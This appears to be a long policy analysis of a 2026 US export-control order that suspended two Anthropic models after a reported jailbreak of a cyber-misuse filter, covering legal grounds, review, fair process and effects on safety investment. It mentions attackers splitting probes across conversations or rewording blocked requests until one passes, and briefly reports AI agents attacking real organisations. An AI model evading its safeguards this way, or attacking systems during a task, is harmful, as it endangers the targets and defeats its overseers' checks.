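It also weakens each day. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. Skipping the review is understandable on a Friday night, but two weeks passed before Lutnick first eased the controls. That was long enough for other agencies to ask why approved defenders had lost access to Mythos 5 because of a flaw in Fable 5's filter. Because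 the order ran "until further notice", nobody had to answer that question by a set date. An order that expired after a week unless Lutnick renewed it with reasons would have stopped just as much on the first night.

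## Legal authority, evidence, equal treatment and review

Most people who wanted to judge the June order couldn't test the danger themselves, because they hadn't seen Amazon's report and couldn't use Fable 5 after 12 June. But they could see whether officials had said what the danger was, whether anyone competent had tested it, and whether Anthropic or a court could challenge the finding. Officials who have to write down their evidence and defend it against an opponent are more likely to notice a mistake, so their restrictions are more likely to fit a real danger.

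This evidence is indirect, because officials can follow every step and still choose badly, or act on a hunch and be right. Silence is also weaker evidence against officials when they have a good reason for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials publish a summary of their case within a month 60% of the time when the case is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak. An outsider who starts at even odds and sees no summary after a month should lower the chance of a strong case to a third. If officials publish only 30% of strong cases because many rest on secret intelligence, the same silence lowers the chance only to about 47%.

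### The two legal grounds

Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute. The regulation is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (15 CFR 744.22). The bureau (BIS) runs export controls for the Commerce Department, and the regulation lets it tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach a military-intelligence end user in China, Russia, Venezuela or one of several other countries. Such an end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance branch of the country's armed services, such as Russia's GRU.

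That is a reasonable basis for keeping Fable 5 away from the GRU. BIS doesn't have to show that the GRU already has the model, only that the risk is unacceptable. The regulation defines a military-intelligence end *use* narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing military equipment. But BIS can also act when an item may end up with a military-intelligence *user*, so the narrow definition probably wouldn't have invalidated the order.

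The word "specific" is a bigger problem, because Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. Under the regulation, officials must review licence applications with a presumption of denial, and applicants must set out what they know about the military-intelligence use or user. Read literally, these rules would have required Anthropic to describe a Canadian hospital's connection to military intelligence when requesting permission to serve it, and then to expect a refusal. The procedure is sensible for reviewing a sale of radar parts to a Russian front company, but applying it to the whole world turned a licence requirement into something close to a ban.

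The statute is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its text, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the president to set up a process in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The Commerce Secretary then controls those technologies, and may use interim controls while preparing a fuller rule. The section expressly mentions informing a person that an export needs a licence, so Congress did foresee letters of this kind.

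It also told officials what to consider first. In identifying a technology, the departments must take into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed it;
- what effect controls would have on its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

They must also allow a period for public comment. When the secretary decides how strict a control should be, he must consider which countries are already under restrictions, who might use the technology, and for what. An official who worked through these points in June would have had to consider whether the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, what the order would cost American developers, and why it covered Canada.

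According to S&P Global, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the order needed no review by other agencies, and contrasted "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments do review. He seems to be right about the regulation, whose text doesn't require BIS to consult anyone. His answer is weaker under the statute, because interim controls under section 4817 apply to technology that the departments have already identified together. Commerce could reply that this identification happened years ago, because in November 2018 it asked the public how to identify emerging technologies in fourteen categories, including artificial intelligence (Ambrose, 2018). But asking for advice about such a wide category is not the same as identifying a technology in it.

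### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if both grounds hold, BIS can require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer. When somebody in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and Anthropic sends only the answer to Paris. Harvard Law Review argues that this probably isn't an export of the model.

The argument depends on the meaning of "release". Giving a foreign person in the United States access to controlled technology counts as a deemed export only if it releases, or reveals, the technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item doesn't necessarily release it, and that the mere possibility of access doesn't either. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, its design or the code that runs it. BIS had also published three advisory opinions on remote software, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown says companies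 have since relied on them to conclude that using a program over the internet is not an export as long as the customer doesn't receive the program. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export control, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival who can copy a model by collecting its answers, a process called distillation, has in a sense received the model. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Showing source code to a foreign person in the United States can be a deemed export, but the rules exclude object code, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct part of the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object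 code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

The comparison is imperfect because distillation may work much better than reconstructing source code. Even so, the risk of distillation hardly justifies treating a student's request for essay help as an export of Mythos.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed a different theory, in which the export is the model's answer. He separates three things the government might control: the weights, the model's dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. The weights are the easiest case legally, but if a model stays on Anthropic's servers, controlling them affects only the company's foreign engineers. For outputs, he points out that export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 writes something that a foreign user needs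 to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic has plainly released it.

This avoids the problem of release, but it covers only some of the models' answers. Export rules already control some technology for developing intrusion software, with exemptions for people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. A working exploit might therefore count, but a patch probably wouldn't, and an answer unrelated to software, such as a recipe, certainly wouldn't. In his letter, Lutnick also named the models but not their outputs or the controlled items they would help to build. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce could justify blocking all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to withhold the dangerous answers. On his theory, the lawfulness of the order depends on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which the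 two sides were already disputing.

Harvard Law Review also mentions a possible exemption for Anthropic, because the export rules don't cover software that is already widely available to the public. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the company's main argument, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic hasn't published it. But it is a bigger problem for Commerce. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, then Anthropic had released it to the general public three days before the order, which looks much like publication. Neither side could use this reasoning for Mythos 5, which only approved organisations had.

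Commerce had few better tools. The Biden administration had added model weights to the list of controlled items, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Treasury's sanctions cover some cloud services for Russia, under a different statute with its own limits. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules, in which BIS could publish the technical features that make a model worrying. Every developer would then have been subject to the same rule and known which models it covered.

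The order's legal basis was fairly strong as applied to foreign engineers who handle the weights, arguable for answers that contain working attack code, and weak for nearly everything else. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The lawyers who had read the letter were more doubtful.

### What a court could review

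Normally a company can challenge a federal order under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge will set the order aside if officials acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. But the 2018 export control act, in a section headed "Administrative procedure", exempts its functions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. The exceptions mainly concern penalties. If Anthropic had ignored the order, it would have been entitled to a hearing before paying a civil fine, but it had no such right to a hearing on the order itself.

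A company can still bring two kinds of claim, that the order violates the Constitution or that officials went beyond anything Congress authorised. The second is hard to win because the company must show that officials plainly exceeded their powers. FedEx brought such a claim after objecting to its liability for customers' packages that break export rules. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that it could review the claim, but applied that standard and ruled against FedEx. Under the same standard, a court could think Commerce had misread "release" and still leave the order in place.

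In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, reviewed an earlier version of the exemption, concluded that it was unnecessary and recommended repealing it. It cited a National Academy of Sciences study that had reached the same view. The Conference accepted that exports are a sensitive subject and wanted judicial review to burden foreign policy and national security as little as possible. Congress kept the exemption anyway when it rewrote the law in 2018. Because of the exemption, a court would not examine the evidence for the June order in the usual way, so a legal victory for Commerce would do little to show that the order was sensible.

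### Twelve questions from Congress

The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) is a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June. Two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, signed it and asked him twelve questions. The first two are about legal authority. In one of them, the members cite the wrong paragraph of section 4817 for the public comment requirement, though the requirement exists. The other ten are a reasonably complete list of what a fair process would contain, and the last column of this table restates them as standards.

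| Criterion | Questions | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A factual basis | 3, 4 | A written finding that names the danger and the tests behind it |
| Qualified evaluators | 4 | Testers with the right skills, whom officials identify at least to the developer and Congress |
| Notice and a chance to fix | 6, 7 | A written warning with a deadline, unless the harm cannot wait |
| The same standard for all developers | 5, 12 | One threshold, which officials check against every comparable model |
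| Conditions for lifting | 8, 9, 10 | A test that the developer can pass, and a date for the decision |
| A named decision-maker | 11 | One official who signs the order and answers for it |

The members wanted a reply by 26 June and offered to hear secret material in a classified session. Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 on the day the reply was due. Commerce does not appear to have published an answer, and Kessler's testimony in July is the closest thing to one.

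Kessler described the factual basis for the order only in general terms. He wouldn't confirm or deny reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said BIS had relied on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The letter itself included no basis for the order, according to the Bloomberg report that News Times carried. If an evaluation existed on 12 June, officials could have shown Anthropic a summary that evening.

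When a member asked who had carried out the evaluation, Kessler said that such work normally belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. S&P Global doesn't report him saying that CAISI had tested the Amazon bypass before Lutnick signed the letter. Other officials had told reporters that they checked Amazon's findings with the NSA. Both agencies have people who could judge an exploit, but the public still doesn't know which of them judged this one or what they concluded.

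Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) makes an awkward point for Anthropic. The power to block models that Amodei had called for depended on a third-party assessment and covered only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The June order concerned cyberattacks, and the evidence came from a third party, Amazon. Amazon had shown that a technique worked, but somebody else still had to assess how much an attacker would gain by it. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its own AI models, so it isn't the kind of assessor that lawmakers would choose.

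The only evidence about notice is the two sides' conflicting accounts of phone calls, which is why the dispute about it has never ended. A two-line email at one o'clock naming the flaw, the remedy and the deadline would have taken no longer than a call and would have left a record that everyone could now read.

One official said that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level. That level could have served as a general standard for developers, but nobody published it or a way to measure it. Semafor reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners, which is some sign that officials applied similar caution elsewhere. But OpenAI did so at the government's request, before a general release, while Anthropic received an order with the threat of prosecution. Given the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic, Just Security thought it natural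 for people to wonder whether the company was a target. It suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment.

Kessler's testimony made the problem of equal treatment worse. President Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers voluntarily give the government a model up to thirty days before release. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't. The tool in question is a regulation about foreign military intelligence. If BIS uses it against developers who decline to take part in a voluntary programme, it could treat two equally dangerous models differently because only one developer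 cooperated. Rewarding cooperation can be good policy, but officials need some authority for it beyond this regulation.

In his first letter, Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not what Anthropic would have to prove to end the requirement. For two weeks, engineers who wanted the model back had no stated target to meet. Lutnick revealed the conditions only as he relaxed them. On 26 June he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach the wrong people, and Axios noted that he didn't elaborate on what Anthropic had promised in return.

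The order comes closest to meeting the criterion of a named decision-maker. Lutnick signed the letters, so anyone who objects can identify who is responsible, and in the second he wrote "I have determined" that the safeguards were good enough for trusted partners. Who made the original decision is less clear, because Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross had led the talks on 12 June and neither signed the order. At the July hearing, Kessler had to defend a judgement that he said was the responsibility of another part of the department.

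### What Anthropic and its allies asked for

In its statement on the night of the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". These criteria are hard to disagree with, but they are also hard to check. Officials defending the order could say that it was fair and that the NSA had supplied the technical facts. The House members' questions are more useful because each has an answer that somebody can look up, such as a date or the name of an evaluator.

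The open letter organised by the security expert Alex Stamos came two days later. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, it was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" and addressed to Lutnick and Cairncross. The signatories published it on a website called Free Fable and wanted the government to lift the controls. Some of them cared about procedure, as the title suggests, and AI Village, which helped draft the letter, wrote of returning to a more grounded process. But most of their argument concerned the danger. They said that the bypass allowed only secure code review and that several other models, including an openly available Chinese one, could do the same. The second point in effect answered the House members' fifth question, about whether the ability was unique, which the members asked four days later.

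None of these documents specifies how strong the evidence must be. The House members asked what threshold Commerce had applied but did not propose one. A developer could accept every criterion in the table and still argue for a threshold that no restriction could meet. A credible report that an outside expert has reproduced seems enough to justify a short pause while engineers investigate. Keeping a model off the market for months ought to require a direct test of what attackers gain from it. Congress could write into law that longer restrictions require stronger evidence. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

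### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, and that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has shielded from some economic controls. It asked the judge to cancel the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement.

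Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI systems "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

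Export lawsuits often end this way. Courts decide only live disputes, and a dispute usually becomes moot when officials withdraw the control. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit dismissed an arms exporter's appeal after the State Department wrote that it would stop denying the company's licence applications. The court also vacated the lower court's judgment, so nobody could rely on that either. The government made a similar argument in the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a long fight over files for printing guns, saying the claims were moot because the State Department no longer controlled the files. A control that lasts eighteen days can cause harm and end before a judge reads the first full brief.

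Legion might have been able to continue its case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List although the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Fable 5, so Legion would have had a decent argument that the dispute was still live. But a small company whose product works again has little reason to pay lawyers to establish a principle, so courts probably won't decide the legal questions until there is another order.

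### The free-speech objection

Some opponents of these controls think a fairer process wouldn't make them acceptable, because the government would still decide what software people may publish or use. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

The leading case about software arose from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but deliberately did not extend that holding to object code. The panel's ruling never became binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government loosened the rules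 in the meantime.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this history to frontier models. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model, which researchers write for other people to read, but not its weights, which are numbers for a machine. They also think it probably protects text that a person produces with a model's help. If so, a rule against access to Fable 5 would be at least partly a rule about speech.

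They still think a government could require approval before a developer releases a dangerous model. They distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order forbidding scientists to publish their research, from an administrative one, such as a licensing system. The government can defend a classic restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Courts can uphold a licensing system under a less demanding test if the system gives applicants enough procedural protection. The Supreme Court described that protection in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and bear the burden of proof there.

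Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants much tougher limits on AI than anything in the June order, so Mark and Scher had reason to look hard for a lawful way to impose limits. Their analysis still counts against an order like Lutnick's, which had no time limit and offered no hearing, and for which Congress had removed the usual judicial review. They also expect courts to require Congress to pass a law before an agency decides a question as large as who may use AI. If they are right, the people who most want the government to be able to stop a model have the strongest interest in giving it a proper procedure for doing so.

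The same objection also has a basis in statute. The Berman Amendment, a provision of sanctions law, forbids the president to block the exchange of informational materials. Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit that export controls lack. That isn't quite right for section 4817, which bars the Commerce Secretary from using its powers over any technology described in the same part of the sanctions law. The limit has exceptions for some security controls, and Lutnick could still have relied on the military-intelligence regulation. But if a court agreed with Legion that a model's answers are informational materials, section 4817, one of his two legal grounds, would be in doubt.

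### Secrecy and speed

An official could accept all these criteria for ordinary times but argue that they don't suit an emergency. The evidence may come from spies, publishing a jailbreak shows everyone how to do it, and a hearing gives attackers another week to act. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions, share part of this worry, warning that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

Secrecy is a better reason for withholding evidence from the public than from the developer. Anthropic already had Amazon's finding, so officials protected nothing by leaving it out of the letter. They may have had good reasons to hide how the NSA had checked it, or how they knew about a China-linked group with access to Mythos. Even then, the law provides ways to share secrets with a few people. The 2018 act's compliance assistance provisions allow the president to set up a system for giving companies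 information "in classified form as appropriate" and to issue security clearances to people responsible for complying with the controls. Congress also said that at least half of the members of Commerce's advisory committee on emerging technology should hold clearances. People with these clearances could have reviewed the evidence over a weekend.

Courts have already considered what the government must disclose when it uses classified evidence against a company. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms it had bought near a Navy training site in Oregon. Two years later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the government owed Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to reply, but could withhold the classified evidence. This modest requirement leaves a company arguing against evidence it can only partly see. A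 judge who reads the classified evidence in private can partly compensate for this, although judges who hear only the government's side tend to believe it.

The need for speed is a good reason to hold the hearing after the order, as happens under food law. If a company won't voluntarily withdraw food that could kill people, the Food and Drug Administration can order it to stop selling at once, but must offer a hearing within two days. The order stays in force in the meantime, so the company can't use the hearing to delay complying. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had a hearing by the evening of Sunday 14 June. Its senior technical staff were in Washington that day, trying to find out what officials wanted.

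Officials can also give their reasons after issuing an order, as long as the law sets a deadline. Reasons given late may be excuses invented after the fact. A short deadline, such as three days, would reduce that risk by making officials commit to their reasons before they know how the dispute will turn out. In June, officials gave several reasons for the order but never had to say which would justify keeping it if the others no longer applied.

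The last of the usual remedies is automatic expiry. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it expires after at most fourteen days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it and records the reasons. Under the same limit, Lutnick's letter would have expired on 26 June, the day he let approved organisations have Mythos 5 again. He would have had to explain why Fable 5 should stay offline for the four more days before he released it.

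Expiry dates can become a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, usually with a page or two of familiar wording. An expiry date restrains officials much more if someone other than the person who issued the order must approve the renewal.

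## What blunt restrictions do to developers who invested in safety

Anthropic got Fable 5 back after eighteen days, but by then every developer planning a frontier model had seen how the government treated a company that had taken unusual precautions. Safety investment is the money, staff and training effort a developer spends, and the usefulness it gives up, to make its model safer. Most of it is voluntary in the United States. If the government treats careful and careless developers alike, developers may decide that the extra care isn't worthwhile.

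No published study has measured whether the June order had that effect. The evidence consists of Anthropic's account of its own costs, what companies did over the following months, some theoretical work, and studies of rules in other fields.

### When safeguards pay for themselves

Suppose safeguards cost a developer 10 units of profit, a ban would cost it 200, and it cares only about profit. These figures are invented. Safeguards might affect the chance of a ban in any of these ways:

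| Effect of safeguards on the chance of a ban | Expected loss from a ban without safeguards | Expected loss from a ban with safeguards | Net gain from safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cut it from 30% to 5% | 60 | 10 | +40 |
| They leave it at 20% | 40 | 40 | −10 |
| They come with openness about the danger, which raises it from 15% to 25% | 30 | 50 | −30 |

If officials go easier on careful developers, safeguards cost a developer 10 units and save it 50. If officials ignore safeguards, the developer spends the 10 units and gets nothing back. If its openness about the danger attracts officials' attention, it loses 20 units on top of the cost of the safeguards.

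The threat in the middle row is serious, with an expected loss of 40, but it gives the developer no reason to build safeguards, and doubling the cost of the ban wouldn't change that. With these figures, safeguards pay for themselves only if they lower the chance of a ban by at least 5 percentage points.

Economists would say that the middle row lacks marginal deterrence, a term that comes from George Stigler. Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More* traces the idea to the Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria in the 1700s. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) argued that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence, because otherwise an offender has no reason to stop at a small one. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Stigler added that convicting innocent people encourages crime in a similar way, since it reduces what anyone gains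 by staying innocent.

Unlike Stigler's offenders, who choose to offend, developers don't choose to have their models jailbroken, but they do choose how much effort to put into limiting what an attacker could get, and a penalty can depend on that. Suppose testers find some flaw in a quarter of all new models, however careful the developer was. If a careful developer then receives a repair order that costs 20 units, and a careless one receives a ban that costs 200, safeguards save a developer 45 units per model on average, even though they don't make flaws less likely.

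Fable 5 was probably a case of this kind, because its wide safety margin made some minor bypass likely. In the statement that thezvi quotes, Anthropic said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. If that is true, Fable 5 counted as jailbroken only because Anthropic had tried to block something its competitors allowed. When a government reacts to jailbreaks without asking what they unlock, it gives developers a reason to block less.

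Developers have other reasons to invest in safety, including the fear of lawsuits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages and so with little to fear from a court. But according to the paper, courts probably would not hold a developer liable for harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because it is so hard to prove who caused them. Reputation matters too, since customers avoid a product that embarrasses them. And some people build safeguards because they think releasing a dangerous model without them would be wrong. A developer with strong enough motives like these will pay the 10 units in any row of the table, but in the bottom row it pays another 20 for being honest.

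A ban that ignores safeguards can still discourage companies from building dangerous models at all. If a developer faces a 20% chance of a ban whatever precautions it takes, it can avoid the expected loss by building less capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested something similar when he wrote that the June order might make investors more nervous about ever-larger models. For people who want frontier development to slow down, this effect could outweigh everything else in the table. But the deterrent requires officials to restrict every model above some level of danger, and in June other capable models stayed on sale.

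### What Anthropic spent on Fable 5

Anthropic hasn't said how much Fable 5's safeguards cost, but it has described some of what went into them. In the month before the launch, its most important of the year, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber misuse. It hasn't said how many people that was. Anthropic also made the safety margin much wider than in any earlier release, knowing that the extra refusals would frustrate customers.

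The best-documented burden is the rule that Anthropic may keep Fable 5 customers' data for thirty days. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers. Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks show up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. An attacker may also reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through, which is hard to notice if the developer stores none of the requests.

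According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of this rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI models, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to let Anthropic store its secret test questions. Anthropic had said on 12 June that the rule had real drawbacks. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it wrote that the rule posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and that same month it reaffirmed zero retention for approved business customers.

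Anthropic then partly relaxed its retention rule. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers had pushed back and that the company changed its approach with its next release. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system designed with more than 100 customers. Each customer keeps the thirty days of data in cloud storage it controls, where Anthropic's software checks for signs of misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page that lists the models under the retention rule, still gives thirty days as the default for Fable 5.2, added on 9 November.

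This counts against the claim that the June order discouraged safety investment. Anthropic kept its most expensive safeguard through the suspension and applied it to two more public models. It loosened that safeguard in response to customers who could get better terms from a rival. Competition was already making this kind of investment hard to sustain, and a government that wants more of it would have to offset that pressure.

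Competition may also reduce the business developers lose by using the safeguard. OpenAI has previewed its own system for spotting misuse across many requests without letting its staff read them. If either company's system works, developers will be able to look for patient attackers without losing customers who need privacy. Nobody outside the two companies can tell yet whether the systems work, because neither company has published an independent audit of its design.

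### The price of candour

In a 13 June post reproduced by thezvi, David Sacks defended the order by using Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos against the company. He also argued that calling the jailbreak minor didn't fit "Anthropic's brand as the AI safety company". A developer that had never warned about its model would have faced neither argument. In the spring, Sacks had praised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 widely.

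Some members of the public were harsher. thezvi complains about how many people saw the order as a fitting punishment for *saying* that the models were dangerous, including some who thought Anthropic should have kept quiet. These people had no influence on the order, but a company deciding how much to publish will have read their comments.

None of this shows that Anthropic's candour caused the order. Amazon supplied the finding, and officials had already threatened export controls in the dispute over who could use Mythos. Government testers would probably have discovered the model's abilities even if Anthropic had said nothing in April. In June, candour hurt the company mostly by letting officials quote it against itself once they had decided to act.

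That may still be enough to make the next developer careful about what it says. Without lying, it could run fewer tests, give up sooner when trying to get a model to do something dangerous, describe the results in general terms, or publish less about how its safeguards fail. A nervous company would cut a sentence like the model card's disclosure that the UK's AI Security Institute had achieved a substantial jailbreak.

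The terms on which Anthropic got its models back add to the temptation. Anthropic promised officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier", and a developer bound by such a promise has a reason to judge its next model only a modest improvement. Anthropic's own retention rule has the same weakness. It covers models whose abilities are, according to Anthropic's help page, "a substantial step up from prior generations" and would create more risk if misused. Anthropic decides which models qualify, and it loses some customers with each model it adds.

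So far, companies' behaviour doesn't match the prediction. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on its list. Between July and September, the company and OpenAI disclosed the incidents in which their AI agents had attacked real organisations, although outsiders would probably have uncovered some of those anyway. But understatement is very hard for outsiders to detect, because a company may never have run the test that would have produced the evidence.

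### Two games about safety rules

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses how rules change safety investment, using a game between two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. A regulator may first set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, the developer brings the model up to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further.

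In the simplest version, a safer product earns more, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Call the safety level after the developer's work *s*, the final level *f*, and the developer's share of revenue *d*. With the other constants set to 1, the profits are:

developer's profit = *d* × *f* − *s*²

specialist's profit = (1 − *d*) × *f* − (*f* − *s*)²

If the developer and the specialist split revenue equally and there is no rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of about 0.19. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, slightly less than the product already reaches, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist then does all the safety work and makes a profit of only about 0.005, while the developer's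 profit rises to 0.245. The product ends up at 0.49, less safe than without the rule.

That loss is tiny, but the same formulas give a larger loss for a weaker rule. At a minimum of 0.38, the developer still does slightly better by leaving all the work to the specialist, so safety falls by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer goes back to investing as it did before. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, there is always some weak rule on the specialist that backfires, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. They also found the effect when they solved almost 50,000 games by computer in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

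Rules that cover both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product becomes twice as safe and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company was willing to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rule provides that assurance. The paper's remedy is a stricter rule for more companies, so citing its title as an argument against regulation is misleading.

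The game leaves out most of what happened in June. It has no bans and no jailbreaks, the regulator never makes a mistake, and there is only one developer. So it can't show that the order reduced safety investment. It does help explain Anthropic's trouble with data retention, because the company had taken on the burden of a precaution it could not count on others to match. A rule that required every frontier developer to look for misuse across many requests would have removed that disadvantage. Anthropic asked for something similar on 30 June, when it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

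A newer study, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), has a more reassuring result. Tsoy analyzes a game in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The firms bear the costs when the chatbot causes harm, and the provider invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. In this game, a minimum standard never reduces the combined safety investment of the provider and firms, whichever of them it applies to.

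Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simplified costs and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters as well. In the earlier game, the companies fix their shares of the revenue before the developer starts work, so the developer keeps its share even if it does nothing for safety. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates afterwards, so it can charge the firms for the work it has saved them.

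Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little in safety even without a rule, because the firms get part of the benefit without paying for it. An overly strict standard cuts everyone's profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Larger fines for accidents also cut profits, but they increase safety investment because a company can lower its fines by having fewer accidents, as in the top row of the invented table.

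Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, which were the government's stated worry about Mythos, and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. An order that officials issued within a day, on disputed evidence, is far from perfect enforcement. Neither study uses data on real companies, so they are better evidence that an effect is possible than of how large it is.

### Foreign staff and rivals

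Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's best models, but the effect on the company's work is unknown. They were without Mythos 5 for only two weeks and had other Anthropic models in the meantime. Nobody has published an estimate of how much research the order delayed.

Engineers at AI companies use their latest models to help build the next ones, and some people fear that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could run out of control. Because the order took Mythos away from foreign engineers, Dean Ball called it "plausibly (and to be clear, accidentally) the first regulation" of this process, in a post that thezvi quotes. People who fear the process could count the delay as a benefit, but the order would have slowed foreign engineers working on safeguards just as much as those working on the next model.

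The claim that rivals gained also rests mostly on inference. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their products needed a substitute for eighteen days, and they could buy one from OpenAI or several other developers. There are no public figures on how many switched or how many came back. Rivals' advantage may have shrunk during the suspension, since the government also got OpenAI to limit its first release of GPT-5.6.

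### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

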